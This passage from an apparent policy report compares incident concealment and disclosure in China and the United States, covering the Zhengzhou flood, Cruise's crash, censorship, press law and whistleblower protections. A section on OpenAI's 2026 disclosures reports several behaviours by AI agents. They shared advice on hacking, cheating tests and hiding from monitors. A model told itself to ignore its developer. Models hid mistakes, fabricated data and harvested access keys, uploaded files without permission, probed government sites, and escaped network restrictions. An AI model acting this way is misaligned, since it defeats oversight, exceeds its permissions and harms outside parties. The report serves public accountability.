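Uncovering all this took an investigation too large for any government to repeat after every accident. The team read more than 90,000 documents, questioned people over 450 times and took tip-offs from the public. Its findings appeared on January 21, 2022, six months after the flood. Henan's disciplinary authorities punished 89 officials, and the police arrested eight company employees on suspicion of crimes related to construction and safety failures. Xu Liyi, the city's Party secretary, received a severe warning and a demotion.

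It is hard to tell how much of this punishment was for the concealment. The published decision on Xu criticises his preparation for the flood and his handling of the emergency, but does not specifically mention hidden deaths. An official in another city who read it would learn that a disaster can end a career, but could not easily tell whether hiding deaths had made Xu's punishment worse. By the arithmetic above, officials who draw that lesson are more likely to conceal deaths. Caixin's *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022) called underreporting "a systemic practice among local authorities", though it also welcomed the investigation as a step towards openness.

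Zhengzhou's officials hid deaths from Beijing. The central government can also hide facts it knows from the public or from other countries. Critics have accused China of both kinds of concealment in the SARS and COVID-19 outbreaks. Inspectors, tip-offs and harsher treatment of local officials can reduce only the first kind. The frankness of the Zhengzhou report is also weak evidence of how Beijing would treat its own failures. According to the summary that the State Council published, the city had failed to carry out the central leadership's decisions, so publication did the central government little harm.

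Both kinds of hiding could happen with AI incidents. A Chinese developer could hide an incident from the provincial regulator, the province could hide it from Beijing, and Beijing could keep it from everyone else.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi's detection system failed to recognise that she was underneath. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

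The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what happened next in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The first news stories blamed the taxi for the whole collision and left out the other driver, who had fled. Cruise had a 14-second video that disproved this, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. The clip did not show the dragging, which the executives did not yet know about.

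At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, an engineering director, posted in a channel of 77 employees that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00, where staff discussed the dragging. At 6:45 the senior leaders considered correcting their public statement and decided against it, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. One employee told another that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". For the rest of the day, press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

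Cruise treated its other audiences differently:

| Audience on October 3 | What Cruise showed or told it | When it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the dragging, and the "complete stop" statement | October 5–6, from a local politician |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full 45-second video, with a discussion of the dragging | The same day |
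| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The full video over a faulty connection, with no mention of the dragging; later the video file | After watching the file |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video over a faulty connection, with no mention of the dragging | Later, from another government agency |

Cruise's staff had agreed to play the video without explaining it and wait for questions. A company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" in the notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting. During the meeting, the video kept freezing, nobody asked about the movement, and nobody from Cruise brought it up.

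That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and, about an hour later, a written report that omitted the dragging. The report was supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging. At least one of the lawyers who reviewed it did, but they did not correct the omission. A week later the paralegal filed an update stating that there was nothing new. Cruise could omit the dragging partly because it had assigned the report to someone who did not know about it. Simple models of concealment, in which whoever files the report knows the facts, do not cover this case.

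On October 5 a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise about the dragging, having heard of it from Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Cruise decided not to answer. *Forbes* published the story the next day, four days after the collision. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California, saying that the cars were unsafe around pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in a written crash report on November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement under which Cruise paid $1.5 million.

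In November 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise followed a safety compliance programme and cooperated with investigators. By the time of the agreement, the employees Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

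Cruise's motives remain in dispute. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it did not interview the regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence an investigation. That admission deserves more weight than the firm's findings, although a company may admit a charge to end a case, and one set on deceiving NHTSA would be unlikely to have sent it the full video. There is much less doubt that Cruise knowingly gave the press a false account.

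Hiding the facts was a bad decision even judged only by Cruise's own interests. The fines came to $2 million, but the suspension halted the company's driverless business in its home state, and large layoffs followed. Cruise's leaders had badly underestimated the chance of exposure. The collision happened on a public street, and three city agencies had seen the full video. An engineer had warned on the first morning that outsiders could work out the dragging by comparing footage from before the impact with videos on social media.

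### OpenAI, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems in which the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it based on anonymous accounts from two people who knew about it. The Star also published the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

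According to those two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another state. The first is a fair reason not to notify customers. The second is weaker, because the FBI is much better placed than a software company to find out whom a hacker works for, and it could not investigate a breach it had not heard of. At least one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, saw the breach differently and warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

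Not telling the FBI fits the definition of concealment if OpenAI's executives expected agents to investigate, but it is closer to mere silence if they thought the matter trivial. Fortune (2024) also reported that the company had not alerted law enforcement, and neither outlet described any penalty. A similar theft today would still fall outside California's SB 53.

### How the cases differ

Concealment happens in both China and the United States, as the Zhengzhou, Cruise and OpenAI cases show. Zhengzhou's officials feared for their careers, and Cruise's executives feared more bad headlines while trying to expand in San Francisco. Both groups controlled information that could hurt them. These cases are known only because the concealment failed, so they cannot show in which country concealment is more common.

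These cases suggest that the two countries uncover hidden incidents differently. In Zhengzhou, residents could doubt the figures, but the true ones came out only through a central government investigation, which needed the approval of the Party's central leadership. Once that was given, the government could send in a dozen ministries and agencies and punish officials up to the head of the city. No other body could have ordered an investigation on that scale. In San Francisco, nobody needed permission to reveal the facts. Peskin answered to the city's voters and *Forbes* to its owners, so neither the company nor the DMV could stop the story. But the American route depends on outsiders knowing something, and after OpenAI's breach the hacker was the only outsider with a reason to talk.

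How quickly the facts came out probably depended more on witnesses than on the country. The public learned of the dragging within four days, the full account of Zhengzhou within six months, and the OpenAI breach about fifteen months after the company's staff meeting. The OpenAI case, the slowest of the three, was American and most resembles a failure inside an AI laboratory.

China punished officials by name, while the American authorities fined the company and left it to remove the staff responsible. The DMV could hurt Cruise badly because driverless taxis need a permit, which the state can suspend in a day. American developers need no permit to train a frontier model, so a regulator that discovered a hidden training accident would have no equivalent power to stop the work.

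## What the public learns: Chinese censorship and American press freedom

*Forbes* did not need official approval to report that a Cruise taxi had dragged a woman along the street. A Chinese editor with the same facts would first have to check whether the propaganda authorities had sent instructions about the accident. American readers have a different problem, because the law lets newspapers print almost anything they know about an AI company but gives them no way to find out what the company conceals.

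### How Chinese authorities restrict the news of a disaster

The Communist Party's propaganda departments send instructions to newsrooms, and the internet regulator, the CAC, sends them to websites and social media platforms. These instructions often restrict coverage without banning it, for example by telling outlets to use only text from the state news agency Xinhua, keep the story off the front page, or close the comments.

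Platforms then remove what users post. Chinese law makes them responsible for illegal content on their services, so they employ their own censors and keep lists of forbidden keywords. They tend to delete more than the authorities have asked for, because they would rather annoy some users than risk a fine or closure.

Chinese police can detain someone for up to ten days for spreading rumours that disturb public order. Since 2015 the criminal law has also allowed up to three years in prison for knowingly spreading false reports of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency, and up to seven if the consequences are serious.

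The local government or a ministry issues an official account of the event. From then on, the media can safely print only that version, and anyone who contradicts it risks a visit from the police, even if the account later turns out to be wrong.

The SARS outbreak shows how these controls worked before social media. The first cases of the deadly respiratory disease appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Secrecy rules at the time treated an infectious disease as a state secret until the Ministry of Health or a body it authorised announced it. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang traced what followed in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004). An expert report on the disease, marked "top secret", reached the provincial health bureau on January 27, 2003, but nobody with the authority to open it was available for three days. On February 8, people in Guangzhou began texting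 each other about a "deadly flu". Provincial officials confirmed 305 cases on February 11.

Newspapers then covered the disease widely for almost two weeks. Some began to question how the government had handled it, and on February 23 the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage, shortly before the annual meeting of the national legislature. Two days earlier, an infected doctor from Guangzhou had checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus from there to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April, after the army surgeon Jiang Yanyong told reporters that Beijing was hiding cases, the government raised the capital's count from 37 to 339 in one day.

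The authorities reacted faster to COVID-19. Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of an unexplained pneumonia on December 31, 2019. The next day the city's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about it, and state television repeated this nationwide. Police also reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. In the first week of January the CAC ordered news sites to use only government material and not to compare the disease with SARS, according to *No 'Negative' News* (2020), an investigation by *The New York Times* and ProPublica. The investigation drew on thousands of leaked directives and memos from the CAC's Hangzhou office, so it is better evidence of what the censors wanted than of how every city carried out their orders.

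Wuhan announced no new cases for much of the first half of January, while the city and provincial legislatures met. On January 20 a senior doctor confirmed on state television that the virus was spreading between people. Chinese reporters then published unusually frank reports from Wuhan for about two weeks, until the leadership tightened control and sent more than 300 journalists from central state media to the area.

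One Chinese institution publicly regretted the police action. On January 28 a commentary on the Supreme People's Court's social media account argued that it might have been a good thing if people had believed the "rumour" that SARS was back, because they would have worn masks and avoided the market linked to the first cases. The rumour named the wrong virus, but those precautions could still have saved lives.

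### What the censors delete

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, measured some of the COVID-19 censorship as it happened. In *Censored Contagion* (2020), Lotus Ruan, Jeffrey Knockel and Masashi Crete-Nishihata examined two platforms. One of them, the live-streaming service YY, stored its list of banned words inside its app, where the researchers could extract it. They found that YY added 45 terms about the outbreak to the list on December 31, the day of Wuhan's first announcement, including "unknown Wuhan pneumonia".

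WeChat, China's main messaging service, filters messages on its own servers, so the researchers set up a group chat between a Chinese account and foreign ones, sent text from news articles through it, and noted which messages failed to arrive. They then removed words one at a time to work out which combinations had triggered the filter. They found 132 blocked combinations in January and another 384 in the first half of February. Many concerned the country's leaders, but others were neutral, such as "pneumonia", "disease control and prevention", "virus" and "medical journal" in the same message. The true number must have been higher, since the researchers could find only combinations that occurred in the articles they tried. They could not tell which terms the government had requested and which WeChat had chosen itself.

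An earlier and much larger study found censors to be more tolerant. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded more than 11 million posts from 1,382 Chinese sites soon after they appeared, and later checked which had been deleted. Censors had removed about 13 percent, most of them within a day. They were no more likely to delete harsh criticism of the government than praise. They deleted most heavily on subjects that had brought people together outside the government's control, or might do so. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, for instance, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted posts about the salt rush, although they had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

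These posts date from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power and tightened control of the internet. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky also argued, in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), that many of the critical posts that survived were responses to government requests for comment, and that unsolicited criticism fares worse. Still, the salt rush helps explain why WeChat blocked neutral messages about a virus. News of a danger can send people into the streets or the shops no matter whom they blame for it. A complaint about a chatbot's bad advice would probably survive on a Chinese platform today. Censors would be much more likely to remove a post reporting that a model had escaped from a laboratory and reached hospital computers, and they would do it in the first hours, when hospitals most needed the information.

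Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) offers a mathematical model of why the Party permits any critical journalism. The central government cannot watch every local official, so reporters help it by exposing corrupt or incompetent ones. But each exposé also shows unhappy readers how many other people have reason to be unhappy, which could help them organise a revolt. The government therefore does best by allowing some reporting on lower-level officials, but less when social tension is high. The model also predicts that when more information escapes the government's control, for example through the internet, the government will restrict the press further to compensate.

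The brief openings during SARS and COVID-19 are consistent with Lorentzen's model, which can show that a policy would make sense but not that officials are following it. If the model is right, Chinese newspapers should have more freedom to investigate a careless carmaker, or a city that covered up for one, than a failure in an AI project that the central leadership has promoted. No such AI failure is known yet, so the prediction cannot be tested.

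### Car crashes and "rumours"

Chinese coverage of driving software has been fairly open when people have died in public. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and burned, killing three university students. Accounts of the crash spread on social media, and on April 1 Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. According to the timeline, the driver-assistance system was in control at 116 kilometres per hour when it detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over. The car struck the barrier a few seconds later at about 97 kilometres per hour. The Chinese press covered the crash at length, and in mid-April the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their driving software could do. The publicity therefore did some good, but reporters depended on Xiaomi for the data.

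In August 2025 a robotaxi run by the technology company Baidu fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. The passenger was unhurt. Baidu could hardly have hidden the incident, because bystanders' videos circulated on Chinese social media.

People who post about such accidents take a risk. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised 14 cases of online rumours that had harmed businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In two of them, men had used AI to fake videos of car crashes. In a third, police in Yangzhou said a man had invented a story that a self-driving vehicle had hit a sanitation worker, and had also claimed that a company's official video of a car drifting was made with AI. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced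 criminal charges.

Some of the content the police punish is plainly fabricated and harmful. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) described an AI-generated video of a glass-bottomed tourist bridge collapsing as people fled. Any government would have reason to act against such a video, and false reports of AI accidents would make true ones harder to believe.

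The Yangzhou case is harder to judge. A faked video can be checked against a bridge that is still standing, but a claim that a vehicle hit a worker could be true, false or mistaken about which vehicle it was. Xinhua reported the police's conclusion but not how they reached it. The police justified the cases partly by the damage to companies' reputations, but a true report of an accident also damages a reputation. Someone who has seen a self-driving car hit a pedestrian but has no video would have to weigh the chance that the police will believe the company.

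### What American law protects

American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, in which the government stops a publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance, but accepted that a government might, for example, stop the press from printing troop movements in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. Even so, temporary court orders had halted the *Times* series for 15 days, which could be a long delay in an AI emergency.

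The press has the least protection when it publishes technical secrets about weapons. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The case suggests that a judge might block an article explaining how an AI model had designed a dangerous pathogen. It would be much harder to block an article reporting only that the model had done so. The government can also prosecute people after publication under the Espionage Act, though it has nearly always charged those who leaked classified documents rather than the journalists who printed them.

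AI companies also have trade secrets, and courts have disagreed about how far these can limit publication. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a man from posting Ford's internal documents on his website, although Ford had shown that he had probably broken trade secret law. But in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a court could forbid someone to post code for unlocking DVDs, partly because the code contributed nothing to public debate. An editor in San Francisco could therefore report an AI accident with little fear of an injunction, but a court would be more likely to forbid printing the code of the model involved.

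Most of what happens inside an AI laboratory leaves no public trace, so the press depends on leaks. People who leak have much less legal protection than people who publish. A California appeals court ruled in 2006 that Apple could not force two news websites to reveal who had told them about an unreleased product. But the Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury about their sources, and Congress has never passed a law that excuses them.

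### OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026

The most revealing month of disclosures by any AI company so far began with outside researchers. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its moderators had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. The agents had swapped advice on hacking, cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors.

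OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not address the employees' claim about executives. The company also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, it said it was "past time for us to define standards".

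The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Unlike the Commission, they had no legal right to a report, and they learned about the wiki from the news.

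On September 16 OpenAI described six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, listed them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries that it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
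- A model searched public code for other people's access keys and then made up earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting sites, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026, without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises passed each other requests and answers through an internal software store.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, although they had instructions to use only local files.

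OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described these as behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months. An upload in October 2025 fits that description only if staff noticed it months later. If so, OpenAI was not concealing the upload for part of the eleven-month delay because it did not yet know about it, but its monitoring had missed a model sending files to the open internet.

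The framework sets a deadline of six business days for publishing simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally take longer and have no fixed deadline. There are sound reasons for this, such as giving a victim time to fix a weakness, but it makes the commitment weakest for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the wiki, where outsiders most need the information. Employees who are overruled when they want to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders, but this would not help if those leaders wanted to keep the incident quiet.

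OpenAI disclosed another set of incidents nine days later. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported that the company's agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no sign that they had obtained private information. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the events dated from the summer and that in one of them agents copied public SEC information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI had found these cases in its own review, but Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, had also been investigating and had brought the company some of the evidence. Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried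 and failed to hack the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. OpenAI did not confirm this.

Hours later the company announced that it had paused training. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web had found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper that draws on OpenAI's report, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run and then extended the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "The incident exposed a gap in our controls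 over network restrictions." The company later said the pause ran from September 20 to October 1.

| What happened | When | When the public learned | What prompted publication | Would SB 53 have required a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a German wiki | About two months in 2026, including June | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Only if the agents' deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
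| Six cases of misbehaviour | From October 2025 | September 16 | OpenAI, eleven days after it admitted the wiki incident | Probably not, though two cases involved deception |
| Unexpected use of government websites | Summer 2026 | September 25 | OpenAI's review and Transluce's investigation | No |
| Agent reached the internet during training | September 20 | September 25 | OpenAI | Probably not |

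California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of these events, since nobody was injured. The wiki agents, which shared advice on avoiding human monitors, and the model that told itself to ignore its developer came closest to falling under the law's clause on deception. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a confidential report anyway.

The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

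Disclosure delays shortened sharply over the month, from most of a year for the oldest of the six cases to five days for the September 20 escape. The new framework probably doesn't explain all of that change. The September 20 incident was simple, the monitors caught it at once, and OpenAI would have had trouble explaining a second long silence so soon after the first. Publicity also brought legal scrutiny. California's attorney general, who had opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI, which published the most that month, was also subpoenaed.

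### Do American companies publish more than Chinese ones?

The most direct comparison is AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), which reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries for a project of the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. It found that 60 percent of the American companies, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks involving their products, services or customers. The organisation has a stake in the result, since the project's stated aim is to argue that the open world, led by the United States, must win the AI race.

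An advocate's count can still be correct. If the thirty companies were split evenly, the result would be nine out of fifteen against none out of fifteen, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The greater concern is what the reviewers counted, because the summary of the review does not define "detailed" or name the companies. The review is also about threat reporting, which in the industry usually means accounts of how criminals and foreign governments have misused a product. A company could therefore publish such reports every quarter without mentioning an accident in its own laboratory.

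The American record of AI accidents comes from very few companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathered 24 cases from public documents that described them in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, supplied 21 of them, and a single OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. An AI agent searched for the cases and may have missed some. Even so, if Anthropic had published shorter system cards, most of this record would not exist. Competition seems to encourage disclosure a little. ABC News noted that several rival developers disclosed their own incidents in the weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

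Chinese developers sometimes publish their models' failures, mostly in technical papers. The most striking example is Alibaba's account of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, which is more detailed than most of OpenAI's six reports. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes the model learning to earn higher marks from an automated grader while getting worse at programming. This is an ordinary research problem rather than an accident, but a company determined to look flawless would have left it out. Academics can also publish unflattering findings about Chinese companies' models. In December 2024, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that an Alibaba model had copied itself in 90 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for a model from the American company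 Meta.

These papers show that Chinese researchers can publish alarming results without submitting them to the propaganda authorities as news, but not that a Chinese company would disclose an accident that had harmed someone or embarrassed the government. The researchers chose what to include, wrote for other specialists, often in English, and could present each failure as a problem their research would help solve. A paper may also take months to reach the public, as the one on ROME did.

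Chinese censors have had no such reason to restrict news of American failures. 北京商报, citing state television, reported the gap in OpenAI's filters, the length of time before the alarm and the decision not to restart the run. It also described three cases at Anthropic, which had reviewed more than 141,000 records of security tests and found that Claude models had reached real servers outside the test environment. Two of the companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The article noted that OpenAI had not confirmed a story, then circulating online, that AI had secretly planted self-copying instructions across the internet. It gave readers more information about accidents at two American laboratories than the Chinese press has ever published about an accident at a Chinese one.

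## Employees and doctors who speak out

The press depends on leaks for news from inside AI laboratories. These leaks are a form of whistleblowing, in which an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. Whistleblowers can also go to people inside the organisation or to the state, and the law treats the three choices very differently.

| Whom the whistleblower tells | China | United States |
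|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | The law forbids employers to punish staff who report workplace dangers, but hospitals and companies can still silence them | California protects risk staff at frontier developers; most other private employees need to report a violation of the law |
| The state | Regulators pay for some reports, mostly about workplace accidents and breaches of market rules | California protects the same risk staff if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority |
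| The press | Police can punish the source for rumours, and prosecutors for leaking secrets | A newspaper can print the story, but the employer can often dismiss or sue the source |

### Jiang Yanyong and Li Wenliang

On April 3, 2003, China's health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old army surgeon, knew from colleagues that one military hospital in the city had about 60 SARS patients and that at least six had died. The next day he sent these figures, under his own name, to state television and to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. Neither used them, but his letter reached foreign reporters, and *Time* published his account on April 8.

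A week later the government let inspectors from the World Health Organization into Beijing's military hospitals. On April 20 it dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor and published the corrected count. Jiang had given the inspectors a number and a place to check it, though he was not the only source of pressure on the government.

The authorities told Jiang to stop giving interviews, though some Chinese magazines praised him that summer. They detained him for about seven weeks in June 2004, after he wrote to the leadership asking it to reconsider its verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen protests, so the detention was not formally a punishment for the SARS disclosure. They restricted his movements on and off until he died in 2023.

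After SARS, the Chinese government built an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre, so that local officials could not withhold bad news. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's hospitals had left the reporting of the first COVID-19 cases to local health officials, who kept them out of the system.

On December 30, 2019, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a patient's test result that named a SARS coronavirus. She alerted the hospital and sent a picture of the result to another doctor. The picture reached Li Wenliang, a 33-year-old eye doctor at the same hospital. He told a private WeChat group of about 150 former classmates that there were seven cases of SARS from a seafood market, and asked them to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Screenshots showing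 his name spread within hours.

The hospital's disciplinary office rebuked Ai Fen. On January 3, 2020, the police made Li Wenliang sign a letter accusing him of false statements that had severely disturbed social order. He went back to work, caught the virus from a patient and died on February 7.

Li's message may have prompted Wuhan's announcement the next day, but so may internal notices from the city's health commission, which leaked the same evening. His death had a clearer effect. After widespread anger online, the national anti-corruption authority sent investigators, who found that the police had acted improperly. The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. China's revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, offers rewards to people who promptly report a new disease and frees them from liability if the alarm proves false. That would help a doctor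 in Ai's position, but it probably would not have helped Li, who told his classmates rather than the authorities.

### What Chinese insiders may report

In 2019 guidance on supervising businesses, the State Council told regulators to set up systems for "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. Employees cannot enforce the guidance in court, and each regulator has to write its own rules.

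The rules for workplace safety are the most developed. Under a 2018 reward scheme, someone who reports a major hazard receives 15 percent of the resulting fine, with a minimum of 3,000 yuan and a maximum of 300,000. Exposing a covered-up accident earns 30,000 to 60,000 yuan for each hidden death, up to the same maximum. The Work Safety Law also forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems. The payments for hidden deaths are well aimed, because they reward people for revealing what officials under a death ceiling want to suppress. But reports normally go to a local office, and that office may answer to the officials who are under the ceiling.

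Going to the press is far more dangerous. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and it now also restricts "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still do harm if released. Passing state secrets to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison and can bring a life sentence. Since 2021 it has also been a crime to give trade secrets illegally to a foreign organisation. An engineer who sent a foreign reporter the logs of a training accident could therefore face prosecution even if nobody had classified the logs.

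These channels are poorly suited to AI developers. The generative AI measures let users complain to the authorities but do not mention a developer's own staff. An engineer could call the cybersecurity hotline or try to invoke the workplace rules, but the workplace rules concern physical dangers at work, so they offer little to someone who has seen a model misbehave in training without hurting anyone.

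### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The terms became public because he and others talked about them.

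Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. The company promised not to take back vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. It did so under pressure from the press, since Kokotajlo had little help from the law.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws cover people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

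### Whom SB 53 protects

California addressed part of this complaint in SB 53, the law that also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the law's employee provisions protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed this group. Contractors don't qualify, and an engineer who maintains the training network probably doesn't either, even though that engineer may be the first to see strange traffic.

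SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports with reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency part of the law. Sayidali and colleagues overlook the second ground when they describe the law as protecting only reports of catastrophic danger. A large developer that departs from its own published safety framework breaks the law, so an employee can report a skipped safeguard without having to believe that it creates a catastrophic danger.

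The employee may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, outside safety researchers, and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developers' own incident reports. An employee who used the office's public portal might have to rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any worker who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation.

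Developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or adopt a contract or policy that prevents such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

Few employees can use these remedies, but they are strong. An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, must consider its effect on other staff, and may make the developer pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

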